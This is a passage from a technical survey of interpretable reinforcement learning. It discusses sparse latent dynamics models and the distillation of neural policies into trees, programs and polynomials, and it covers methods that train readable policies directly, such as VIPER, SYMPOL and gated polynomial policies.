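The method's best result was on the box, where the agent beat PPO with a fifth of the real steps. Wolf and colleagues report that their method also beat the scores published by the benchmark's creators, which their PPO agent did not reach. The result depended on the number of latent states. With three, the controller was worse than PPO, and with one, the agent never learned to control the flow.

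For Burgers' equation, they chose two latent states because the velocity depends on two variables, position and time. That reason isn't convincing, since the velocities around a loop can form any number of independent shapes. Strong diffusion more likely explains why two states were enough. In training, it would shrink even the longest wave around the loop to 2% of its height within a tenth of a second, leaving little but the average velocity. This would also explain why the surrogate needed only one number for the eight actuators, since only their combined push changes the average.

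### What is still readable?

With all 256 readings and k = 5, Wolf and colleagues obtained these equations for the next latent state:

$$z_1' = 0.795z_1^2 + 0.420z_1z_2 - 0.676z_1^3 + 0.224z_1^2z_2 + 0.159w_2$$

$$z_2' = 0.310z_1^3 - 0.454z_1^2z_2 + 0.655z_1z_2^2 + 0.426z_2^3$$

The printed equations are short partly because Wolf and colleagues left out every coefficient below 0.15 after training. None of the trained model's 22 coefficients was zero, and the small ones may matter. At z₁ = 0.1, for example, an omitted term of 0.14z₁ would contribute 0.014, more than the 0.008 from the leading term 0.795z₁². The printed equations are therefore a post-hoc explanation of a longer polynomial, and Wolf and colleagues don't report how well the shortened version predicts.

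The effect of the cut-off depends on the scale of the variables, as with the vehicle's throttle in percent, and the scale of the latent states is arbitrary. If the encoder multiplied both latent states by 10 and the decoder divided them by 10, the predictions would stay the same. But the quadratic coefficients would shrink by a factor of 10 and the cubic ones by a factor of 100, so the coefficients of all terms without an action would fall below 0.15.

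Signs are equally hard to interpret. Suppose an encoder represented the vehicle's speed as s = −2v. Its equation would be

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -0.5\,s - 4u$$

Opening the throttle now appears to push the vehicle backwards. The equation is correct, but a reader can't know that without the decoder. This matters in practice because Wolf and colleagues' surrogate had the flow direction reversed for part of the training on the box. An engineer could have spotted such an error in an equation for the velocities themselves, but not in the latent equations alone.

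In the box, a network turns the single action, the speed along the top edge, into two latent actions. The latent equations are linear in those two numbers, but the effect of the actual speed may be strongly nonlinear. Most of the surrogate's parameters are in its autoencoder, which has 150,785, compared with 510 coefficients in the sparse model. The equations also aren't unique, since the same fluid gave different ones with 48 readings instead of 256, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the latent representation can vary between runs.

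Some properties don't depend on the choice of latent variables. In the equation for s, the vehicle still approaches its final speed at a rate of 0.5, and at full throttle s settles at −8, which the decoder turns back into a speed of 4. A smooth, reversible nonlinear encoder also preserves the equilibria and the rates at which the system returns to them. An engineer can therefore find an equilibrium in the latent equations, decode it and look at the flow it represents, but can't interpret the individual coefficients this way.

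SVD modes are easier to interpret because each coefficient is a weighted sum of sensor readings. The engineer can substitute that sum into the equation and trace every term back to the sensors. So it makes sense to try a linear projection first and use an autoencoder only if that fails.

### Missing measurements

A system can also have too few readings. Suppose a sensor reports only the position x of a weight on a spring. At the same position the weight may be moving left or right, so no equation in the current position alone can predict the next one. Adding the previous reading solves the problem. Without friction, and with an angular frequency ω, successive positions obey

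$$x_{k+1} = 2\cos(\omega\,\Delta t)\,x_k - x_{k-1}$$

Past readings used as extra variables are known as delay coordinates. They make the library large again: adding two earlier sets to the 70 pinball readings would give 210 variables and 22,366 terms up to second order. Readings taken close together in time are also nearly equal, so noise can easily distort the fit. A controlled system may need past actions as variables too.

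There is little evidence on how well delay coordinates work when an agent trains in the sparse model. The cylinder in SINDy-RL comes closest, because the lift and its estimated rate of change contain similar information to two successive lift readings. Zolman and colleagues suggest future work on autoencoders that take a history of readings. Wolf and colleagues showed that an incomplete set of sensors can be enough, but they treated 48 readings as the whole state and used no history, so this wasn't a test of delay coordinates.

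### Contact and other abrupt changes

Polynomial models represent contact poorly. Suppose a puck slides without friction towards a wall and bounces straight back at the same speed. Its velocity changes sign instantly, but a single polynomial fitted to the whole motion would spread that change over a range of positions. An engineer who knows where the wall is can handle the bounce with a separate rule.

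Zolman and colleagues suggest that better coordinates might help, and they do for the puck. If h is the puck's distance from the wall and v is its velocity, then h² − v² and 2hv have the same values just before and just after the bounce. At every other moment, they determine h and v. An autoencoder could in principle find such variables, but neither SINDy-RL nor Wolf and colleagues test this on a system with contact.

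Lunar Lander does involve contact when the craft touches down, but touchdown is only a small part of a flight. The correlations that Dixit and colleagues report could therefore be high even if the errors at touchdown are large. Measuring the errors in the steps just before and after touchdown would be a better test.

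## How can a trained neural policy be turned into a formula, a tree or a program?

An agent with a readable dynamics model can still have an unreadable policy. In SINDy-RL, for example, the sparse equations serve as a simulator, but the policy that PPO trains inside it is a neural network. Distillation replaces that network (the teacher) with a small, readable policy (the student) that imitates it.

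Fitting the student is ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects states, records the teacher's action in each, and fits a formula, tree or program to the state-action pairs. If all the states come from the teacher's own runs, the method is called behaviour cloning.

Distilling a trained network can produce a better small policy than training the small policy directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on earlier work suggesting that networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent a good solution. On the paper's cart-pole task, an older method that trained a tree by reinforcement learning had reached a reward of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. A tree distilled from a network scored the full 200 with a single yes-or-no question.

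### Why small errors compound

Suppose the vehicle's teacher is a network that behaves like u = 2.25 − 2v, which holds a speed of 1 on a flat road. A log of it cruising at that speed contains only one throttle setting, 0.25. The constant policy u = 0.25 is the shortest formula that fits this log perfectly. On a slope that reduces the acceleration by 0.3, the teacher would open the throttle and settle at a speed of 0.93, while a student with the constant policy would keep the same throttle setting and slow to 0.4.

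Even without a slope, the student's own mistakes can take it to states that the teacher never visited. Suppose the student picks a wrong action 1% of the time, and its first mistake in a run leads to unfamiliar states where it keeps going wrong until the end. In a run of 100 steps, it would spend 37 steps off course on average. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, the average would be one step. At an error rate of 0.1%, the average number of steps off course grows roughly with the square of the run's length, so doubling the run from 100 steps to 200 raises it from 5 to 19.

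The usual remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross and two colleagues published in 2011:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add the pairs to the data.
4. Refit the student to all the data, and repeat from step 2.

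On the slope, the first student would let the vehicle slow from a speed of 1 to 0.4, where the teacher's throttle is 1.45. A few pairs of speed and teacher throttle are enough for a regression to recover u = 2.25 − 2v. A neural teacher suits this procedure because it can label any state with little computation, whereas a human expert would tire. However, the procedure requires running the unfinished student, which may be dangerous on a physical machine.

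### Which mistakes matter?

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike. Its guarantee, as Bastani and colleagues restate it, limits the lost reward to roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the student's error rate and u is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause. In cart-pole, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so u grows with T and the limit is again quadratic in T.

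Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the teacher's Q estimates to find the states where a mistake is expensive. Let V\*(s) be the return the teacher expects from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the return from taking action a once and then following the teacher. Without discounting, Q\* is the immediate reward plus V\* at the next state. If the student takes action a_t in state s_t, the shortfall is therefore

$$V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

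When these shortfalls are added up over an episode, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

The right-hand side is what the teacher would have earned minus what the student earned. If the environment involves chance, this holds on average. A good student must therefore keep its shortfalls small in the states it visits, which isn't the same as agreeing with the teacher often.

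Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns off at one door, where it collects a reward of T. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at that door, which it walks past, earning nothing. Another student always walks right and finds a reward just under T at the other end, though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. If we chose the student with the fewest disagreements, we would get the one that earns nothing.

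Standard tree-fitting programs can't minimise the shortfall directly, so VIPER gives each state a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible action there:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

VIPER then runs DAgger with one extra step. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the accumulated data, choosing states in proportion to their weights. Suppose the teacher's Q estimates for the two pushes are 100 and 99 when the pole is upright, and 90 and 5 when it is about to fall. The second state then enters the training set 85 times as often as the first. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. For teachers without Q estimates, it uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action.

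The weights are crude when there are more than two actions. A state where one action is disastrous gets a large weight even if the student only ever chooses between two good ones.

In 2018 experiments on the video game Pong, with the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 against its teacher's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could verify, and even 769 nodes were manageable for that purpose.

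Verification also exposed a fault that test runs had missed. In a simplified Pong, the network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then searched for starting positions from which the tree would lose and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The network didn't fail from that position, so distillation had apparently introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the top of the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. A similar proof for cart-pole covered only ten time steps and relied on a linear approximation of the dynamics.

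Later work found limits to VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out the more basic problem that the distilled tree performs poorly if no tree approximates the teacher well, however carefully one samples the states.

### Searching for a program

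A program can express rules that are awkward to write as a tree, such as a calculation over the last few sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) distilled a neural driving policy for TORCS, a car-racing simulator, into short programs for steering and acceleration.

The engineer first writes a sketch, a grammar that defines which programs the search may consider. For TORCS, the sketch allowed any nesting of if-then-else conditions that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller adds up the current distance from a target, the accumulated distance, and how fast the reading is changing. The sketch left the conditions and all the numbers for the search to fill in.

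The search then works as follows:

1. Train a neural policy, drive one lap with it, and record the sensor histories and its actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions, drive with each, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive with the current program and add some of the histories it encounters, labelled with the network's actions.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune their numbers to bring their outputs as close as possible to the network's.
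5. Keep the closest program, and repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 uses the same remedy as DAgger. Verma and colleagues give the example of a candidate program that steers into a wall. The network never does this, so a log of its driving would not show what to do in that situation. They use imitation to guide the search because reward changes erratically between similar programs, while the distance from the network's actions is easier to minimize.

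The acceleration program that they print uses two of the 29 sensors, the engine speed n and the car's distance from the centre line. In ordinary notation it is

$$u = 3.97\,(n^*-n) + 0.01\sum_{\text{last 5}}(n^*-n) + 48.79\,(n_{\text{previous}}-n)$$

The target n\* is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise, so the car should ease off slightly when it isn't centred. But TORCS normally scales the distance so that the edges of the track are at −1 and 1. On a track ten metres wide, 0.001 would then be five millimetres, so the car would almost never use the higher target. An engineer reading the program could probably delete the condition, a simplification nobody could make by reading a network.

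The programs completed laps but performed worse than the network. However, they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred better to unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the sketch, which rules out most erratic behaviour. By the same logic, a sketch without the right kind of controller would rule out good driving.

### Polynomial policies in SINDy-RL

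Zolman and colleagues distill the policy with the same sparse regression they use for their dynamics models. They simulate the trained network in the learned dynamics model, add a little random noise to the visited states, and record the network's average action at each. Then they fit an ensemble of polynomials to these state-action pairs. The procedure requires no further steps in the full environment.

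The procedure is behaviour cloning because the trajectories come from the teacher. The noise adds states near those trajectories, which helps with small deviations but not large ones. Running the student in the learned model as well would have been a form of DAgger that required few extra resources.

For the swing-up task, the 2024 version compares six sources of states, including a grid over the whole state space, old data from the full environment, and simulated trajectories with and without noise. The simulated trajectories worked well, and adding noise did no harm. The resulting cubic polynomial has at most 55 coefficients, compared with 4,674 parameters in the network, and its median return differed from the network's by about 1%.

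Zolman and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled policies "did not end up being sparse". A cubic polynomial in the five swing-up variables has 55 terms without the constant, and the policy may use nearly all of them. An engineer can still differentiate such a polynomial or find where it equals zero, but would struggle to say in words what it does.

On the pinball flow, the student is a quadratic polynomial. Zolman and colleagues count 66 elements in its library, compared with over 5,000 parameters in the network. Each output can use all 66 terms, so if the policy sets the rotation of the three cylinders separately, it could have up to 198 coefficients, which is still far fewer than the network has.

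The pinball student also outperformed its teacher on flows not seen in training. The Reynolds number measures how strongly a fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity, and flows with higher values are usually less orderly. This flow changes from nearly periodic to chaotic at a Reynolds number of around 115. Zolman and colleagues trained at 100 and tested at 150, 250 and 350. In tests lasting 100 seconds, five times the length of a training episode, the student polynomial consistently collected more reward than the teacher network.

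A distilled copy may outperform the original network because a quadratic can't reproduce every quirk the network picked up from its training conditions, and some of those quirks may be harmful. The swing-up network that became unstable with too much training offers some support for this explanation. A polynomial distilled from it was stable near the upright position and had a median return about 20% higher. Both did much worse than the policies from earlier in training, so distillation recovered only part of the lost performance. The pinball comparison used top-performing agents, so we can't use it to estimate how often a student would outperform its teacher.

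### When the teacher switches between extremes

On the cylinder, the distilled polynomial reduced drag by only 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for its neural network teacher. The teacher applies maximum torque in one direction or the other, with almost nothing in between, and a low-order polynomial can't change that abruptly.

The simplest such teacher applies −1 when a measurement x is negative and 1 when it is positive. To find the cubic ax + bx³ that comes closest in the least-squares sense for x between −1 and 1, set the derivatives of the squared error with respect to a and b to zero. (The constant and the squared term vanish by symmetry.) This gives two equations:

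$$\frac{a}{3}+\frac{b}{5}=\frac12, \qquad \frac{a}{5}+\frac{b}{7}=\frac14$$

Their solution is

$$\hat u(x) = 2.8125\,x - 2.1875\,x^3$$

| x | Teacher | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

At x = 0.1, the student applies about a quarter of the teacher's action. Limiting its output to between −1 and 1 removes the overshoot in the middle, but the student still reaches full strength only when |x| is between 0.41 and 0.87, less than half of x's range. More data wouldn't help, because the student is already the best cubic. A fifth-order polynomial raises its output at x = 0.1 only to 0.40.

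Zolman and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting the network's raw output, cut off at ±5, and limiting the student's torque to ±π/2 afterwards. If the raw output in the example jumped between −5 and 5, the cubic would reach full torque at 0.11 instead of 0.41. On the cylinder, the region of weak control was still too wide. The errors then compounded, and after about three seconds the flow reached states where the polynomials in the ensemble gave very different outputs. The student had difficulty returning to the cycle that its teacher maintains.

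A tree can represent the teacher in the example exactly, with the single test "is x negative?". But a tree with a fixed action at each leaf needs many leaves to approximate a smooth rule. It needs 20 to stay within 0.05 of u = 1 − v for speeds from 0 to 2, while the formula has two terms. For the cylinder, an engineer could combine the two forms by fitting a polynomial to the boundary where the torque changes direction and applying full torque in opposite directions on its two sides.

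Average imitation error can be a poor predictor of which student will control well. In *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, Bakker and Mohammad (2025) wanted a controller small enough for a flapping-wing drone that weighs under 30 grams. They tested their method in simulation on several classic control tasks, mainly a pendulum. There, a polynomial with 13 terms scored −212, compared with −169 for its neural teacher, a small gap given that scores varied by more than 100 between episodes. Controllers built from a library of expressions that a chip can compute in one step scored below −1,000.

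Yet one of the failed controllers imitated the teacher more closely than the 13-term polynomial did. After the coefficients were rounded for the hardware, its mean squared error on the teacher's data was 0.20, against the polynomial's 0.25. A 56-term polynomial had an error of 0.69 but the best score of all the students, −182. These results call for some caution, because the thesis's appendix prints the same equation for controllers that supposedly have different numbers of terms. But they fit the argument behind DAgger and VIPER, since an average over the teacher's states doesn't show which errors hurt performance or which states they lead to.

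### Pruning a tree after distillation

A distilled tree often contains branches it doesn't need. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten simulated tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then cut them down. These are some of the average returns before pruning:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 488 |
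| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander, discrete actions | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| Half-Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the discrete Lunar Lander network was overfitted, which would make this result another case of a student outperforming its teacher. They attribute the losses on the two running robots to the limit on the number of leaves.

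They compare three ways of pruning: limiting the tree's depth, stopping at nodes where nearly all the training examples have the same action, and an adaptive method that did best on most tasks. The adaptive method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the edit if the return is high enough. Otherwise it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After each edit, it merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the policy's behaviour. An engineer can trace how the final tree was produced from a record of every accepted edit and its measured return.

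Ringer and Tokic call the acceptance rule a non-inferiority test. The return has to reach at least

$$R_{\min} = \min\left(\max(R_{\text{previous}}-\Delta,\;\Phi),\;R_{\text{original}}-\Delta\right)$$

where Δ is the largest drop allowed in one edit and Φ is an absolute floor. Suppose the original tree scores 236, Δ is 12 and Φ is 189. The first edit must score at least 224. Later edits may lower the return further, but never below 189. The outer minimum keeps the requirement from rising above 224 if a pruned tree happens to score unusually well.

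In medical statistics, a non-inferiority test has to show that a loss larger than the margin is unlikely given the variation in the data. The method's rule compares only averages, which are noisy. On Lunar Lander with continuous actions, the return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121 leaves, rose to 206 with 32, and ended at 185 with 29. The standard deviations ranged from 91 to 164. With a standard deviation of 130, the standard error would be 41 for an average over ten episodes and 13 for an average over 100. Because the method tests many edits, some harmful ones will pass by chance, so an engineer should test the final tree again on new episodes.

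Pruning by visit count is also risky because a rarely visited branch can be essential, such as one that catches a pole about to fall. Bastani and colleagues weighted their states for the same reason. The return test protects such a branch only if the test episodes include the emergency it handles. Otherwise, removing the branch doesn't lower the measured return, and the edit looks harmless.

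## Can a readable policy be trained directly?

Distillation trains a small policy to imitate a large one, but the best small policy may not resemble any large one. Training the readable policy directly on reward would avoid this problem, but standard training methods aren't suited to trees and formulas.

PPO and other policy-gradient methods run the policy and adjust each parameter in the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. This only works if a small change in the parameter changes the action probabilities. Suppose the vehicle's policy is a tree with a single split, which opens the throttle fully below a speed of 1 and closes it above. If the agent has driven at speeds of 0.8 and 1.3, moving the threshold to 1.1 changes neither action. The estimated gradient is therefore zero, even though the threshold largely determines the speed the vehicle holds. The choice of variable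 to test has no gradient either, because there is nothing halfway between testing the speed and testing the slope of the road. A formula's coefficients change the action smoothly, but the choice of terms has no gradient because each term is either included or left out.

### Growing a tree during training

Q-learning can train a tree without gradients. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf that treats all states alike. Each leaf stores a Q estimate for every action, along with the estimates that its two halves would have under various possible splits. The algorithm splits a leaf when the best split's estimated gain in return, weighted by how often the agent visits the leaf, is large enough. The required gain falls slowly over time and resets after each split. On a simulated navigation task, the resulting trees had about a tenth as many nodes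 as those from an older tree-growing method and earned more reward.

The algorithm never removes a split, so a poor split at the top of the tree is permanent. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, criticizes ordinary tree-fitting programs, which choose one split at a time, for a similar problem and proposes adjusting all the splits together.

### Gradients through hard splits

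Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning in a method called SYMPOL. Each node of the tree keeps a score and a threshold for every state variable. To process a state, it works as follows:

1. Pick the variable with the highest score.
2. Subtract that variable's threshold from its current value, and pass the difference through the logistic function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1.
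3. Round that number to 0 or 1, which decides the branch.

The policy that acts is thus always an ordinary tree with one variable per split. PPO, however, computes gradients as if the tree were smooth, leaving out the rounding and the picking. This trick is called a straight-through operator.

In the vehicle's tree, a speed of 0.8 is 0.2 below the threshold. The logistic function gives 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the throttle is fully open. The true slope of the throttle with respect to the threshold is zero, so PPO instead uses the logistic function's slope at this point, which is 0.25. If less throttle at 0.8 would have earned more reward, PPO lowers the threshold a little. Once the threshold falls below 0.8, the action changes. This substitute gradient often points in a useful direction, but it isn't the gradient of the reward, so even a small step along it can make the policy worse.

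Training a tree is also less stable than training a neural network, because a change at the top of the tree can send many states down different branches. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more data per update as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. They also keep the variable scores small, which makes it easier for a node to switch variables. The critic, which estimates values during training, remains a neural network because nobody needs to read it afterwards.

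They compared SYMPOL with distilled trees of two depths and with a soft tree that they converted after training. A soft tree mixes all its branches in varying proportions, and each split can use several variables, so it has proper gradients but is hard to read. Every method had a million steps, and the scores are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each:

| Policy | Average nodes | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
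|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Converted soft tree | 16.5 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

On Pendulum, the soft tree scored −310 before conversion, so nearly all of the converted tree's deficit came from the conversion. SYMPOL avoids this loss because the tree it trains is also the final one, but that tree can still perform poorly, as it does on Lunar Lander. On the discrete-action version of that task, Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree averaged 233, but it could have up to 1,024 leaves. SYMPOL's advantage over distillation may therefore apply mainly to small trees.

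Marton and colleagues say that their method, SYMPOL, may not be ideal for physical systems, because splits on single variables suit categories better. In a grid world where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.799 for the better of the distilled trees.

Another grid world, in which the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, shows why it helps to read the policy. SYMPOL solved the task consistently, but its tree never tested for the goal. It kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided lava. Marton and colleagues predicted that this policy would fail if the goal moved, and it did, as did the neural policies. When they retrained SYMPOL on random layouts, the new tree did test for the goal.

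### Gates on the terms of a polynomial

*Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) uses TD3 to train a policy that is a polynomial followed by a tanh, which keeps the action between −1 and 1. Each coefficient has a gate z_j, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it.

During training, the gate is random. The algorithm draws a number from a smooth distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then cuts it off at 0 and 1. The gate can therefore be exactly zero, which removes the term, but the probability of this changes smoothly with the distribution's parameters. Instead of counting the terms, the penalty adds up the probabilities that their gates are open:

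$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s))\right]+\lambda\sum_j P(z_j\neq 0)$$

Suppose the vehicle's policy has the candidate terms 1, v and v², with gates that are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The expected number of terms is 1.8. Lowering the last probability to 0.05 reduces the penalty slightly, so gradient descent can close a gate gradually. After training, a fixed rule sets each gate from its learned parameters, and many gates end up at exactly zero.

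The main test was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable systems such as flame fronts. Eight actuators have to bring the system to zero everywhere, based on eight sensor readings m₁ to m₈ and a parameter μ that varies between episodes. A cubic polynomial in these nine inputs has 220 coefficients per actuator. With rounded coefficients, two of the learned policies are

$$a_4=\tanh(-7.52\,m_4-2.66\,\mu m_8-2.13\,m_3m_7-0.69\,\mu^2m_1+0.23\,m_3^2-0.32\,\mu^3)$$

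$$a_8=\tanh(-6.48\,m_8^3-2.66\,m_8-2.99\,\mu^2m_8-1.85\,m_7+1.10\,m_5-0.57\,\mu^3+0.23)$$

Each actuator mainly pushes against the reading of the sensor that shares its number. In the tests, the magnitude of μ never exceeded 0.25, so the last term of a₄ contributes at most 0.005 and an engineer could delete it. The constant in a₈ looks like a fault, because the system is at its target when every sensor reads zero and μ is zero, yet this actuator still pushes with a strength of 0.23.

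The first term of a₄ is steep enough to bring the actuator to 90% of full strength at a reading of 0.2, so a polynomial inside a tanh can switch almost abruptly. This kind of policy might suit the cylinder task in SINDy-RL, where the distilled polynomial switched too gradually, but Botteghi and Fasel didn't test it there.

The gated polynomial policy earned more reward than a neural TD3 policy, both in training and at new values of μ with noisy sensors. It also did so on a second equation, which describes how a substance spreads, drifts and reacts. Outside the training range of the parameters, a polynomial with a LASSO-type penalty did about as well as the gated one, and both did far better than the network. The advantage there therefore seems to come from using a sparse polynomial rather than from the gates. Each result is an average over four random seeds.

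### Searching without gradients

A search method only needs a score for each candidate policy, so it can work with policies that have no gradient. Genetic programming, a form of the genetic search used to find dynamics equations, can also evolve policies. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017), Daniel Hein and two colleagues evolve formulas that compute the action from state variables and constants. They score each formula using a model learned from recorded trajectories, so the search needs no new interactions with the real system, but it may select formulas that exploit the model's errors.

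In 2021, Mikel Landajuela and colleagues combined search with policy gradients in a method called deep symbolic policy. A neural network generates each policy as a formula, one symbol at a time, and is trained on the reward the formula earns as a controller. The probability of generating each symbol varies smoothly with the network's weights, so the gradient is used to update those weights rather than the discrete formulas.

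Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolve ordered lists of rules. Each rule has one or more conditions that compare a state variable with a threshold, plus an action. The agent goes down the list and takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold. For example, the vehicle might have this policy:

1. If v < 0.9, set the throttle to 1.
2. If v < 1.1, set it to 0.25.
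3. Otherwise, set it to 0.

The second rule applies only between 0.9 and 1.1, although 0.9 doesn't appear in it. In a long list, a reader has to remember every earlier rule to know when a later one applies.

BASIL's search starts from random rule lists. It changes conditions and actions, adds or removes rules, and joins the first part of one list to the last part of another. Each list's score is its reward minus a penalty for complexity, and the user can cap the number of rules. BASIL also keeps an archive of good policies that differ from one another, so the search doesn't settle on one type too early and the user has several to choose from.

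The archive sorts policies by features such as their length and average threshold. The average is a questionable measure of diversity because it mixes quantities with different units, such as positions and speeds, and two policies with the same average could behave quite differently. Shahnazari and colleagues report performance comparable to deep reinforcement learning on Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot. These are easy tests for a rule-based method, since Bastani and colleagues solved their version of cart-pole with a single yes-or-no question.

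### Making questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* reformulates the task and leaves the learning algorithm mostly unchanged. Instead of the state, the agent observes only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, which start at the limits of the variable's range. It can either act in the environment or test whether a variable is below some value. Each test incurs a small penalty and tightens one bound, but doesn't change the environment's state. After each action in the environment, the bounds return to their limits.

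Suppose the vehicle's speed is 0.8 and can range from 0 to 4. The agent starts with the bounds 0 and 4 and tests whether the speed is at most 1. It is, so the bounds become 0 and 1, and the agent opens the throttle. The first test is the same at every step because the agent always starts from the same bounds, and whatever it does next depends only on the test results, as in a decision tree. To write the tree down, we give the trained network the initial bounds, record the test it chooses, and repeat this for the bounds that follow from each result. The tree represents the neural network's policy exactly.

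Standard Q-learning needs one correction because the agent always sees the initial bounds again after a real action, so the next observation contains no information about whether the action was good. The method therefore trains a second Q-function that takes the true state as input. It uses this function to compute the learning targets but never to choose actions.

An engineer can limit the tree's depth by forbidding further questions after a fixed number. One test task shows why this can work better than distilling and shrinking a policy. The agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road. One lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward, and avoiding the potholes in the other two requires many questions about the car's position. A shallow tree does best by staying in the safe lane, for a total reward of about 45. VIPER's shallow trees hit potholes because they were trained to imitate an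 expert that weaves between the lanes. The task was designed to be hard for distillation, because pruning the best deep tree can't produce the best shallow one.

When the tree depth was not fixed, the results depended on the learning algorithm. With an algorithm that estimates values from similar past experiences, the method averaged 49.2 on the road, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. With PPO, it averaged 45.4 with trees of about one level, so it had found little more than the safe lane. On cart-pole, both methods reached or came close to the maximum with trees of depth two.

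All these tasks are small. With ten possible thresholds for each of nine variables, the agent would have 90 questions to choose from in addition to its real actions, and would have to make several choices per time step. Marton and colleagues say that the reformulated problem is harder than the original and that the method may therefore be limited to very simple tasks.

### Programs that choose between known rules

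*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) makes the search easier by giving the program ready-made actions. Its method, ProRL, schedules jobs on factory machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. At each step, the program picks one of five rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". It chooses with nested if-then-else conditions, each based on a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free.

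ProRL makes random changes to the current program's structure. For each new structure, it tunes the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which weights are worth trying next. It then keeps the best program and repeats the process. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, on three groups from a standard benchmark:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO choosing rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Constraint solver, one hour |
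|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.48% | 13.95% | 9.95% | 5.81% | 0.00% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 3.90% |

PPO had 10,000 episodes and chose from the same rules. Hu and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the reward, which arrives only when a schedule is complete. This makes it hard for PPO's critic to evaluate individual decisions, whereas ProRL needs only the final score. The best neural schedulers that build or improve schedules directly were ahead on the smallest problems (6.5%) but not on the largest (1.7%).

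However, Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem. With 10,000 attempts at the same problem, ProRL is partly searching for one good schedule, and the results don't show how well a program would handle jobs it wasn't trained on.

To keep the programs readable, they limited the depth to four. A full program with four levels of conditions would have 15 conditions and 90 weights, so a reader could still have a lot to work through. They also prove that the loss in value of the best program, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

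$$\frac{L_V+L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,c^{\,d}$$

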